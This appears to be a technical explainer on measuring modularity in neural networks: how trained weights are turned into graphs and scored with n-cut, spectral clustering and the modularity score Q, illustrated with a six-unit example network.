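# Measuring Modularity and Clusterability in Neural Network Connectivity

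## What it means for a trained network to split into parts

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that work largely on their own. Engineers design it into software and machines, and biologists have found it in brains, metabolism and gene regulation. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind image classifiers and chatbots, gets its internal organization from training. Its designers usually don't specify a division of labour, but it may still divide into parts. One way to check is to represent the trained network as a graph, with its connections as edges, and test whether the graph falls into groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them. A graph's clusterability is how well it divides in this way. It is a separate and harder question whether the groups also do different jobs.

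### The vocabulary of networks

A neural network consists of units, or neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. A common choice of function, the ReLU, sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Weights stay fixed once training ends, so a graph of them describes the network without reference to any data. Activations change with every input, so measurements of them depend on the chosen inputs.

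In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest architecture, every unit in one layer can connect to every unit in the next. A small MLP that sorts 28-by-28-pixel images into ten classes, using four hidden layers of 256 units each, has about 400,000 weights. The weights start out random, and the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts them all slightly to lower the training loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The ordinary loss has no term for how the connections are arranged, so any grouping that appears is a by-product of training.

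This research often adds pruning or dropout to training. Pruning permanently sets weights to exactly zero, usually starting with the smallest, and often does so gradually so that the remaining weights can compensate. Dropout, which is used only during training, sets the activations of a random selection of units to zero at each step, often half of a layer. This makes the network less dependent on any few units and reduces overfitting, in which a network does well on the training examples but worse on new ones.

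Language models use a more elaborate architecture, the transformer. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which runs from the first layer to the last. Every component reads from this stream and adds its output back into it. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it there. MLP blocks work on one token at a time, and their hidden units are called MLP neurons. Heads and neurons in different layers have no dedicated connections between them, so they pass information through the shared stream.

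### Two claims under one name

Suppose an insurance company occupies two floors, and its internal call records show that people constantly call others on their own floor but rarely call the other floor. The records alone establish that the company is modular in one sense. They don't establish that one floor handles cars and the other houses, because both floors might handle the same mix of claims. In a different company, car and house specialists might sit together and talk all day while each handles only their own kind of claim, and the call records would show a single group. To learn who does what, someone has to watch the work, or send one floor home and see which claims pile up.

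Modularity has two senses, structural and functional. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, define a structurally modular network as one with discrete groups that connect much more densely internally than with each other. They define functional modularity as the degree to which potential modules, which may or may not be the structural ones, perform specialized and distinct functions. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, treats the two as components of a single idea. A network needs structural separation to have modules at all, and studying those modules one by one teaches us little unless they specialize in different functions.

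If a network has perfect structural modularity, listing its units group by group makes the table of weights block-diagonal, as *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025) puts it, with all the nonzero entries in square blocks along the diagonal. Real networks fall short of this by varying amounts, so the field needs scores for modularity and an estimate of what chance would produce.

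Functional modularity has no equally clear definition. Béna and Goodman derive four properties of a module from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules. A module carries out only a sub-function of the whole task, responds only to certain types of input, can be damaged without stopping the other modules from working, and has restricted access to information outside itself. A group of units can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, it might respond only to handwritten digits but produce results that every other group depends on.

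Researchers can test the property about damage directly by ablation, which means switching off chosen units and measuring what the network can no longer do. The most convincing result is a double dissociation, in which removing group A harms one task and spares another, and removing group B does the reverse. Finding only half of this pattern is much weaker evidence, because the harmed task may be more sensitive to damage of any kind. Researchers still have not settled on one measure of modularity, and *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* describes defining and quantifying it as an open problem.

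Structural modularity does not by definition imply functional modularity, or the reverse. A structural score is computed from the weights without reference to a task, while a functional score is computed from activity or behaviour and need not involve the weights. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes the same modularity formula twice for one network, once on the weights and once on the correlations between units' activations. One reason to expect the two to be related is that units that build on each other's results need connections, while units with unrelated jobs do not. But a connection that a network does not need may survive training if it does no harm. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how closely structure and function go together, and Béna and Goodman found that even quite strong structural separation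 does not guarantee specialization.

### The motive: reading a network part by part

Most people who measure modularity in artificial networks hope to understand how the networks work. Filan notes that the largest ones have had trillions of weights and that a single neuron can connect to more than 10,000 others, so nobody can inspect them neuron by neuron. He contrasts two views of how networks work inside. In the first, layers represent increasingly complex features of the input, from edges to corners to parts of objects. In the second, a deep network resembles a computer program with many steps, and some of its intermediate values work like counters or pointers and correspond to nothing in the input. Filan leans toward the program view, and people can read programs largely because they are divided into subroutines that can be understood one at a time. In a system without such parts, understanding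 any component requires understanding a large fraction of the others.

He is also concerned about a safety problem called goal misgeneralization. An agent that always finds an object in the same place during training may have learned to reach the object or to reach the place. It behaves the same either way until someone moves the object. If researchers could isolate the part of the network that sets the target, they might be able to tell which goal the agent learned before that happens.

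A researcher who works from the weights does not have to guess in advance which inputs will bring out the interesting behaviour. But weights come without labels, and neuroscience has faced a similar problem. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point to the worm *C. elegans*, whose neurons and connections biologists have fully mapped. The map alone was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. Sorting such a map into groups would at best help a researcher decide where to look next.

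### Why single neurons may hide a split

A weight graph usually has one node per neuron, and a partition assigns each node to exactly one group. This works well if each neuron has one function, but many do not. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties of the input, and reports that neurons with a single clear meaning seem rare in large language models.

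Their explanation is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. In their account, it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, not necessarily to a single neuron. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*. Shared use of the space by features in these directions is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others seem slightly active too.

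Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small networks, trained on synthetic data, that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference between them does little harm, and the ReLU filters out some of what remains. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

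If it does carry over, it makes neurons harder to sort into groups. A neuron that helps both to recognize French grammar and to recall chemistry has strong connections to the other neurons involved in each task, so some of those connections will cross a boundary wherever a partition puts it. With enough neurons like this, a network could handle grammar and chemistry quite separately and still have a weight graph that looks like a single cluster.

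The residual stream raises a more basic difficulty, because nothing in the transformer's design singles out its individual coordinates. One can rotate them all and undo the rotation in the weights that read from the stream, and the model will compute exactly what it did before, with different weights. MLP neurons are more natural units, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This somewhat encourages features to line up with neurons, though Elhage and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee it. Filan mentions later work which found that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, favours certain axes of the stream, so its coordinates may not be wholly arbitrary in practice. Still, grouping stream coordinates needs more justification than grouping neurons.

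A poor division of the weight graph is therefore only weak evidence against the network having parts that do separate jobs. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that people have too often confused "neurons are not specialized" with "the computation is not modular", since modules may lie along directions that each mix many neurons.

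### Where the question came from

Biologists asked why modules exist long before anyone clustered the weights of an image classifier. The puzzle arose from simulated evolution, in which researchers mutate a population of small networks and select those that best meet a fixed goal. The resulting networks are usually not modular. Even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that raise its fitness and make its modules less distinct, according to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*.

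In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed a solution in which the goal changes over time but every new goal recombines the same sub-problems. Under these "modularly varying goals", the simulated networks evolved a module for each sub-problem and quickly rewired the links between modules when the goal switched. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a version simple enough to solve with equations and suggests why such changes speed up evolution. Bacteria from more changeable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks, which gives the idea some support from nature. But it is unclear how many real environments change in this way, or fast enough to matter.

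*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested a simpler idea, which neuroscientists had already proposed, that connections take resources to build and maintain, and modules are a side effect of saving those resources. The networks performed a task from the changing-goals experiments. They had to report whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina" both contained an object, so the problem splits naturally in two. One set of 50 runs selected only for correct answers. Another set also selected, more weakly, for a low connection cost, defined as the summed squared length of all the connections.

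After 25,000 generations, networks evolved with a connection cost had a median modularity score *Q* of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for networks evolved without one. *Q* is the share of connections inside groups minus the share expected by chance. The networks evolved with a connection cost also did slightly better at the task. When Clune and colleagues switched the goal from "both sides" to "either side", these networks adapted in a median of 3 generations, while the others took 65.

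To test whether the groups matched the two halves of the problem, Clune and colleagues split each network at its best division and checked whether the left and right inputs landed in different groups. They did in 56 percent of the runs with a connection cost and in none of the runs without one. That is a large difference, but many networks with the cost still divided elsewhere, even though the task was chosen because it separates neatly into halves. In a second experiment, the networks had to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on, a task with no separable halves. The connection cost raised *Q* there too, though to a lower level. Pressure to save connections can evidently produce structural groups even when the task has no sub-problems to assign to them.

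More recent work has found other pressures with a similar effect. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that training with noise, or with an equivalent penalty, led networks to learn modular solutions to modular problems.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan et al., 2020) extended this work from evolved toy networks to ordinary trained ones. Filan and colleagues trained image classifiers in the standard way, pruned 90 percent of the weights, and ran a graph-clustering algorithm on the rest. They chose pruning as a stand-in for the biological pressure to minimize connections. The units of an MLP have no positions, so its connections have no length, but Clune and colleagues had obtained similar results when they penalized only the number of connections, which is close to what pruning does. The classifiers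 often divided into clusters better than randomly shuffled copies did.

The preprint called each cluster a "module" and used "modular" and "clusterable" more or less interchangeably. In 2021 the group replaced it with two papers, one on how well the weights divide into clusters and one on whether those clusters have specific functions. Filan's thesis also covers the two questions in separate chapters.

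## How a trained network is turned into a graph

A clustering algorithm needs a graph, but a trained network is a collection of weight matrices. To build the graph, researchers must decide what counts as a node, which pairs of nodes get an edge, and how strong each edge is. Different choices may divide the same network into different clusters. Two networks that compute exactly the same function can also give different graphs.

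### Neurons as nodes, weights as edges

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) uses the most direct construction for an MLP. Each input pixel, neuron and output becomes a node. Edges connect only nodes in adjacent layers, and the strength of each edge is the absolute value of the weight between them. The small image-sorting MLP described earlier gives a graph with 1,818 nodes and one edge for each weight, or about 40,000 edges after pruning removes 90 percent of the weights. Filan and colleagues leave out neurons that lose all their connections in pruning, since these no longer play any part in the network.

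A small example network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, two hidden units, *c* and *d*, and two outputs, *e* and *f*. The weights from *a* to *c*, *b* to *d*, *c* to *e* and *d* to *f* are 3. The weights from *a* to *d*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *f* and *d* to *e* are 1. The strong edges form two chains, so the natural partition is {*a*, *c*, *e*} and {*b*, *d*, *f*}, with only weak edges between the groups.

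The graph leaves out much of what determines a network's behaviour. Taking absolute values removes the signs of the weights. If the weight from *d* to *e* were −1 instead of 1, activity in *d* would lower *e* instead of raising it, but the graph would be the same. Signs also determine whether two routes through a network reinforce each other or cancel out, so a unit can have strong edges along both routes to another unit and almost no net effect on it.

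The graph omits the direction of connections too. In the network, *a* feeds *c* but not the reverse, while the edge between them in the graph is the same both ways. A unit that sends output to many others therefore looks the same as one that receives input from many others. Signs and direction must be removed because spectral clustering, the method these researchers use to find groups, works on graphs with undirected, non-negative edges.

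Biases are also missing from the graph. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum before applying the nonlinear function. A ReLU unit with a large negative bias may output zero for every input in the dataset. Its connections then have no effect on the network's output, but they keep their full strength in the graph.

Finally, the graph contains no information about the data. If a corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image, its weights never affect the output during training, so the training loss doesn't change them. Unless a penalty or pruning shrinks them, the edges from that pixel keep their random starting strengths and count as much as equally strong edges that do affect the output.

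### Channels as nodes

Convolutional networks, a common architecture for images, need a different kind of node, so Filan and colleagues use one node per channel. The network computes each channel in a layer by sliding small grids of weights across the channels of the previous layer, so the channel responds to the same pattern wherever it appears in the image. A graph with a node for every position would repeat the same weights thousands of times.

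Each pair of channels in adjacent layers has one grid of weights between them, often three by three, called a kernel slice. The strength of the edge is the slice's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Filan and colleagues also tried the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, and got similar results. Both norms discard the spatial pattern of the weights, so a slice that detects vertical lines can have the same norm as one that blurs the image.

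The graph of a convolutional network omits the input layer and the final fully connected layers, which turn features into a classification. A network with three convolutional layers of 64 channels each becomes a graph of 192 nodes. The graph of an MLP includes its inputs and outputs, so scores for the two architectures cover different parts of a network and are hard to compare directly.

Many convolutional networks also apply batch normalization between layers. For each channel, this step subtracts the mean of the channel's values, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant. After training, the mean and standard deviation are fixed running averages, so the step only rescales and shifts the channel. Filan and colleagues fold the rescaling into the edge weights. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and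 colleagues, 2021), a companion paper by much the same group, gives the factor as γ/√(σ² + ε), where σ is the standard deviation and ε is a small constant.

Without this correction, the edge strengths would mean little. If all the weights into a channel were ten times larger, its standard deviation would be too, and batch normalization would cancel the difference. Folding the normalization into the weights cancels it in the graph as well. The standard deviations come from activations during training, so the graph includes a little information about the data.

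ResNets, a family of image classifiers, have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer to a later one. Hod and colleagues treat a unit that feeds several layers as a separate neuron for each of those layers. One unit can then appear in the graph more than once, and its copies could be assigned to different clusters.

### Edges from activity and from training

Hod and colleagues also build graphs from neurons' activations, without using the weights. They run the network on a validation set, record each neuron's activations, and connect each pair of neurons with a strength equal to their squared Spearman correlation. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it equals 1 if the images that produce higher values in one neuron always produce higher values in the other, even if the relationship isn't linear. The researchers preferred it to ordinary linear correlation because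 networks are nonlinear. They use the activations from before the ReLU because how negative a value is may indicate how clearly a feature is absent.

The resulting graph is much denser. It can link neurons that have no weights between them, such as those in the same layer or in layers far apart. But two neurons that both respond to bright images will correlate even if neither influences the other. The edges may also change with a different set of images. Squaring removes the sign here too, so neurons that always respond in opposite ways get as strong an edge as neurons that respond alike.

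The same researchers varied how much of the network goes into each graph. One version covers the whole network, and the other builds a separate graph for each layer from that layer and its neighbours. With two kinds of edge and two scopes, they had four ways to cluster each network. They found no clear difference in how well the clusters did on their tests of specialization. This surprised them, because they had thought less information might produce worse clusters. Individual results varied, with activation graphs doing better on one test for a mid-sized image classifier and weight graphs doing better on another for a small MLP.

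*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) treats one weight matrix at a time as a bipartite graph, with the layer's input neurons on one side, its output neurons on the other, and edges only between the two sides. In the six-unit network, the first layer is a two-by-two table with 3s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere. The algorithm sorts the rows into groups and the columns into groups. This works for any matrix inside a large model, but the groups in one layer don't automatically correspond to the groups in the next. Units *c* and *d* are the columns of the first table and the rows of the second, so the two groupings have to be made to match before a module can span several layers.

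The entries of the table can be weights or can come from gradients. A gradient has one number for each weight, which measures how quickly the loss changes as that weight changes. Golechha and colleagues use the average cosine similarity of these gradients, which measures how closely their directions match. They reason that weights that update together probably belong to the same circuit. Building this graph requires training examples and a loss function as well as the trained weights, because gradients depend on all three.

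### Connections through the residual stream

In a transformer, components in different layers connect only through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed how to calculate the strength of such a connection.

The simplest case is a connection between two neurons. A neuron in layer 2 writes to the residual stream by adding its activation times a fixed direction *w*. A neuron in layer 9 reads from the stream by taking the stream's dot product with a fixed direction *r*. Because the stream sums everything written to it, the layer-2 neuron contributes its activation times *r·w* to the layer-9 neuron's input, ignoring a normalization step. The number *r·w* therefore acts as a weight between the two neurons, although the model does not store it. Elhage and colleagues call the matrices of such products virtual weights, which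 link each layer to every later layer.

This makes for a very large graph. GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, has about 630 million pairs of components in which one can write to the other. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores every such pair with a coupling coefficient:

*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

Here *W* is the matrix through which the earlier component writes to the stream, and *R* is the one through which the later component reads from it. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *C* is 0 when the later component reads nothing that the earlier one can write. It is 1 only when each uses a single direction and the two directions coincide. For a pair of neurons, *C* is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between *r* and *w*. In a two-dimensional stream, a neuron that writes along (3,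 4) and one that reads along (1, 0) have a coupling of 3/(5 × 1), or 0.6.

Heads use many directions at once, so for them *C*² is a weighted average of the squared cosines between each direction the reader uses and each direction the writer uses. A direction's weight is its share of the matrix's total squared strength.

A head also reads from the stream in three ways, to compute queries, keys and values. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token it can attend to, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it copies. An earlier head can affect any of the three, so each pair of heads gets three coupling coefficients. With induction heads, for example, an earlier head adds to each token's stream a record of the token before it. The induction head uses that record in its keys to find the token to copy.

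For pairs of heads, the formula is the same as the composition score from 2021 by Elhage and colleagues, who applied it to a small two-layer model without MLP blocks. By default, they subtracted the average score of random matrices with the same shapes. Wang extended the formula to neurons and to the matrices that carry tokens into the stream and predictions out of it, and derived the chance level exactly. If the writer's directions are random relative to the reader's, the expected value of *C*² is 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the stream. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the typical coupling by chance is about 0.036.

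Golechha and colleagues also use the letter *C*, but for the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside the groups of a given partition. That quantity is unrelated to the coupling coefficient, which describes one pair of components and involves no groups.

Wang keeps an edge in the graph only if its coupling is unusually high compared with others of the same kind between components the same number of layers apart. Requiring only above-chance coupling would keep too many edges, because training moves most pairs of heads away from chance, and nearly half of the head couplings in GPT-2 small are significantly above it. The stricter test leaves 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate edges between heads.

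In a transformer, layer normalization is applied to the stream before a component reads it. This step centres the stream's values, divides them by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a constant. Wang folds the centring and the learned factors into the reading matrices. The division cannot be folded in because the standard deviation changes with every token. The division scales everything a component reads by the same amount, so it does not change which writers couple most strongly to a given reader, but it does make the strength of a path through several components uncertain.

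*C* can be low even when everything written gets through, which matters for heads. If a writer and a reader both use all *d* dimensions equally, their *C*² is only 1/*d*, exactly the chance level. A forum post, *formalizing composition*, describes an alternative by Nick Turner and Jack Strand that divides by a tighter upper limit on ‖*RW*‖, which would give this pair a score of 1. Wang keeps the original formula and considers the low score correct, because a pair that communicates equally in every direction shows no selective alignment. The choice depends on whether an edge should mean that information can pass or that two components have become specially matched.

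In either version, the edges show which components could communicate, and Wang describes the result as a map of potential connectivity. Two strongly coupled heads may still exchange little information on a particular text.

### One function, many graphs

Another problem is that the edge strengths in an MLP with ReLU units can change without changing the function the network computes. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Suppose someone multiplies *c*'s incoming weights, and its bias if it has one, by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10. The activation of *c* is then ten times larger for every input, but *e* and *f* receive the same inputs as before.

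The rescaling changes the normalized cut, or n-cut, which is the sum over the groups of the share of each group's edge weight that leaves the group. A lower n-cut means the groups are better separated. In the original network, the edge weights of *a*, *c* and *e* add up to 16 when counted unit by unit, and 4 of that goes to the other group. The same holds for *b*, *d* and *f*, so the n-cut is 4/16 + 4/16, or 0.50. After the rescaling, it is 12.1/72.7 + 12.1/24.1, or about 0.67.

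| | Original | *c* rescaled | Either one, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*–*c* | 3 | 30 | 1.34 |
| *b*–*c* | 1 | 10 | 0.45 |
| *a*–*d* | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| *b*–*d* | 3 | 3 | 1.34 |
| *c*–*e* | 3 | 0.3 | 6.71 |
| *c*–*f* | 1 | 0.1 | 2.24 |
| *d*–*e* | 1 | 1 | 2.24 |
| *d*–*f* | 3 | 3 | 6.71 |
| n-cut of {*a*, *c*, *e*} and {*b*, *d*, *f*} | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| n-cut of {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*d*, *e*, *f*} | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.13 |

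In the last row, rescaling *c* also changes which partition is best. The lowest n-cut for two groups now comes from splitting the network into {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*d*, *e*, *f*}, which cuts through both of the original chains. Its score of 0.41 is lower than the original network's best, so the network appears more clusterable even though its function is unchanged.

Filan and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained networks with a penalty for being hard to cluster. Rescaling can create more weights close to zero, and cutting those removes little total weight, so training could reduce the penalty without making the network more modular. To prevent this, they normalize the weights after every training step. For each hidden neuron, they rescale the incoming weights and bias together so that their Euclidean norm is √2, then multiply the outgoing weights by the inverse factor, which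 leaves the network's function unchanged. They chose √2 to suit a standard weight initialization for ReLU networks.

The normalization turns both versions of the six-unit network into the same network, shown in the last column, so training can no longer lower the penalty by rescaling individual hidden neurons. The best partition is again {*a*, *c*, *e*} and {*b*, *d*, *f*}, with an n-cut of 0.50.

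The scores still depend on a convention. The n-cut of {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*d*, *e*, *f*} is 1.00 in the original network and 1.13 after normalization, and neither value is the true one. Normalized weights allow a fair comparison between networks only if everyone uses the same rule. The rule also weakens the incoming edges of a neuron with a large bias, because the bias counts toward the fixed total but has no edge in the graph. Normalization also does not restore the signs, the direction or the data.

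Filan and colleagues describe this step only for training with the penalty. For ordinary MLPs, they build the graph directly from the trained weights. Nothing in ordinary training favors a difference as extreme as the tenfold rescaling. Many training runs also penalize the sum of squared weights, and the rescaling would raise that sum for *c* from 20 to about 1,000. But smaller differences in scale between neurons can still affect an n-cut, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone how much of it is due to them.

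Two of the other constructions avoid the problem. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 does not change their ranks, so Spearman correlations stay the same. The coupling coefficient divides by the norms of both matrices, so it does not depend on their scale either. But this also discards real differences in strength, so a head that barely changes the residual stream can have the same coupling to a later head as one that writes a hundred times more strongly.

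## How a division into groups is found and scored

The six-unit example network can be split into two groups in 31 ways, but for the 1,818 nodes of the small image-sorting MLP, the number of ways has 547 digits. Researchers therefore need a score to rank divisions and an algorithm to find a good one without trying them all. Work on neural networks mostly uses three scores, the normalized cut, the modularity score *Q* and the inside-weight fraction *C*. All three favour the natural division of the six-unit network, but each fails in a different way on harder cases.

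### The normalized cut

The normalized cut, or n-cut, builds on three quantities. The degree of a node is the total strength of its edges. The volume of a group is the sum of its nodes' degrees, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once from each end. The cut of a group is the total strength of the edges connecting it to the rest of the graph. In the six-unit network, *c* and *d* have degree 8 and the other four units have degree 4. The group {*a*, *c*, *e*} has a volume of 16 and a cut of 4.

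One could simply look for the division with the smallest cut. But as von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, that often just separates one node from all the others. Separating *a* from the rest of the six-unit network cuts edges with a total strength of 4, exactly as much as separating the two chains. The n-cut avoids this by dividing each group's cut by its volume:

n-cut = cut(*X*₁)/vol(*X*₁) + … + cut(*X*ₖ)/vol(*X*ₖ)

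Each term is the share of a group's edge strength that leaves the group. All the edges of a lone node leave it, so its share is 1, the highest possible. Putting *a* in its own group therefore gives an n-cut of 1 + 4/28, or about 1.14, well above the 0.50 for the division into two chains. Multiplying every weight in the graph by the same number doesn't change the n-cut, so it does not fall merely because weights grow or shrink together during training.

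Filan and colleagues interpret the n-cut as a probability. Suppose we cut every edge in half, and each half keeps the strength of the whole edge. We then pick one of the *k* groups at random, and pick one of that group's edge halves with probability proportional to its strength. The chance that this edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by *k*. For the two chains, it is 0.25.

Some papers halve the formula. Von Luxburg's printed definition includes a factor of one half, although her later derivations match the version without it. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* mentions in a footnote that the preprint's n-cut differs from the standard definition by a factor of 2. Halving the formula would change the six-unit network's score from 0.50 to 0.25, so anyone comparing n-cuts from two papers has to check which version each uses.

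### Spectral clustering

Finding the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly for every large graph. *A Comprehensive Survey on Spectral Clustering with Graph Structure Learning* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the all-or-nothing nature of the assignment, since each node must belong entirely to one group. Spectral clustering drops this requirement, solves the easier problem that remains, and then converts the answer back into groups. Filan and colleagues use a version that Jianbo Shi and Jitendra Malik published in 2000 for dividing images into regions. It has four steps:

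1. Write the edge strengths in a matrix *A*, with one row and one column per node, and put the nodes' degrees on the diagonal of a second matrix, *D*.
2. Compute the normalized Laplacian, *D*⁻¹(*D* − *A*). The row for *a* has 1 in the column for *a*, −3/4 in the column for *c*, −1/4 in the column for *d*, and zeros elsewhere.
3. Find the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per node, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant. That constant is the eigenvalue.
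4. Use the *k* numbers for each node as its coordinates, and sort the resulting points into *k* groups with the k-means algorithm. K-means starts with *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

The Laplacian subtracts the weighted average of a node's neighbours from the node's own number. If every node has the same number, the result is zero, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. In a connected graph, its eigenvector contains no information about groups. The second eigenvalue of the six-unit network is 0.5, and its eigenvector gives 1 to *a*, *c* and *e* and −1 to *b*, *d* and *f*. For *a*, the neighbours average 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0.5, and subtracting this from 1 leaves 0.5, which is half of *a*'s own number. The six nodes lie on two points, one for each chain, so k-means finds the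 two chains.

To see why this works, suppose each node has a number, and each edge is scored by squaring the difference between its two nodes' numbers and multiplying by the edge's strength. The sum of these scores is small when strongly connected nodes have similar numbers. If two groups have equal volume, and the nodes have the number 1 in one group and −1 in the other, only the edges between the groups contribute. The six-unit network has four such edges, each with strength 1 and a squared difference of 4, so the sum is 16. Dividing by the volume of the whole graph, 32, gives 0.5, which is the n-cut. The same calculation works for groups of unequal volume if the two numbers are adjusted for the difference in volume.

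The lowest n-cut for two groups is thus the lowest total for any two-valued list. Spectral clustering allows any real numbers instead, subject to conditions that rule out giving every node the same number or shrinking all the numbers toward zero. The list with the lowest total is then the second eigenvector, and that total is the second eigenvalue. For *k* groups, the same reasoning leads to the first *k* eigenvectors.

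The easier problem includes every genuine division among its candidates, so its best score cannot be higher than the lowest n-cut. In the six-unit network, this score and the algorithm's n-cut are both 0.5, so no other split into two groups has a lower n-cut. For *k* groups, the sum of the *k* smallest eigenvalues is a lower limit on the n-cut. In a larger network, the algorithm's n-cut will usually be above this limit, and the true minimum will lie somewhere between the two.

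The last step, converting numbers back into groups, can go badly wrong. Von Luxburg stresses that the result has no guaranteed quality. She describes a family of ladder-shaped graphs, with half the rungs missing, on which a close variant of the algorithm fails. The variant measures a group by its number of nodes instead of its volume. On a graph with 400 nodes, the best balanced division cuts across the ladder and removes 2 edges, but the variant cuts lengthwise through all 100 remaining rungs, 50 times as many. She attributes the popularity of spectral clustering mainly to its simplicity, because it reduces the task to standard linear algebra.

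K-means adds some randomness, since different starting centres can lead to different groups. The software that Filan and colleagues used tries 10 starts by default. They found the clustering less stable for large image classifiers and raised the number to 100.

### What the eigenvalues guarantee

If a graph consists of *k* completely separate pieces, its *k* smallest eigenvalues are all 0. The Cheeger inequalities extend this to pieces that are only nearly separate. For two groups, let ρ₂ be the lowest value one can achieve for the larger of the two leaving shares. If λ₂ is the second eigenvalue, then:

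λ₂/2 ≤ ρ₂ ≤ √(2λ₂)

A second eigenvalue near 0 therefore guarantees that a good division exists, and a large one rules one out. In the six-unit network, the lower limit is 0.25, which is exactly the leaving share of the division into two chains. The upper limit is √(2 × 0.5) = 1, which is uninformative because no leaving share can exceed 1.

Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011), in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, extended the Cheeger inequality to any number of groups, *k*. The lower limit becomes λₖ/2, and the upper limit is √λₖ times a quantity that grows like *k*². *Spectral bounds of multi-way Cheeger constants via cyclomatic number* (2024) points out that such upper limits can be trivial for large *k*. Filan and colleagues usually look for 12 groups, and an upper limit of exactly *k*²√λₖ would then fall below 1 only if the twelfth eigenvalue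 were under about 0.00005. The lower limit is therefore more useful for neural networks, because a high eigenvalue shows that *k* well-separated groups do not exist.

The theorem also does not cover the k-means step of the algorithm. Lee and colleagues' proof replaces k-means with a random division of the coordinate space, and they left open whether one could analyse k-means itself in this setting. A low eigenvalue therefore shows that good groups exist, but k-means could still miss them.

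### The modularity score *Q* and the Louvain algorithm

*Q*, the inside share minus the chance share, is the score that Clune and colleagues used for their evolved networks. If the whole graph has total edge strength *m*, and group *i* has internal strength *eᵢ* and volume *dᵢ*, then:

*Q* = Σ [*eᵢ*/*m* − (*dᵢ*/2*m*)²]

The second term is the chance that both ends of an edge would fall in group *i* if every edge were cut in half and the ends reconnected at random. The chance that one end falls in the group is *dᵢ*/2*m*, so the chance that both do is (*dᵢ*/2*m*)². Reconnecting the ends doesn't change any node's degree, so a group doesn't score higher merely for containing strongly connected nodes.

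The six-unit network has a total edge strength of 16, of which 12 lies inside the two chains, so the observed share is 0.75. Each chain has half the volume, which makes the expected share 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and *Q* is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Treating the whole network as a single group gives a *Q* of 0.

Finding the highest *Q* is NP-hard too, so researchers use approximate methods. One of the most popular is the Louvain algorithm, which Vincent Blondel and colleagues published in 2008. Each node starts in its own group. The algorithm visits the nodes one at a time and moves each to the neighbouring group that raises *Q* the most, or leaves it in place if no move helps. When no single move raises *Q*, the algorithm merges each group into one large node and starts again on the smaller graph. It stops when a full round fails to raise *Q*.

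When each unit of the six-unit network is in its own group, *Q* is about −0.19. Moving *a* into *c*'s group raises *Q* by 0.125, while moving it into *d*'s group would leave *Q* unchanged, so the algorithm puts *a* with *c*. It then puts *b* with *d* for the same gain. Adding *e* to {*a*, *c*} and *f* to {*b*, *d*} raises *Q* by about 0.09 each time, to 0.25. Merging these two groups would lower *Q* to 0, so the algorithm stops.

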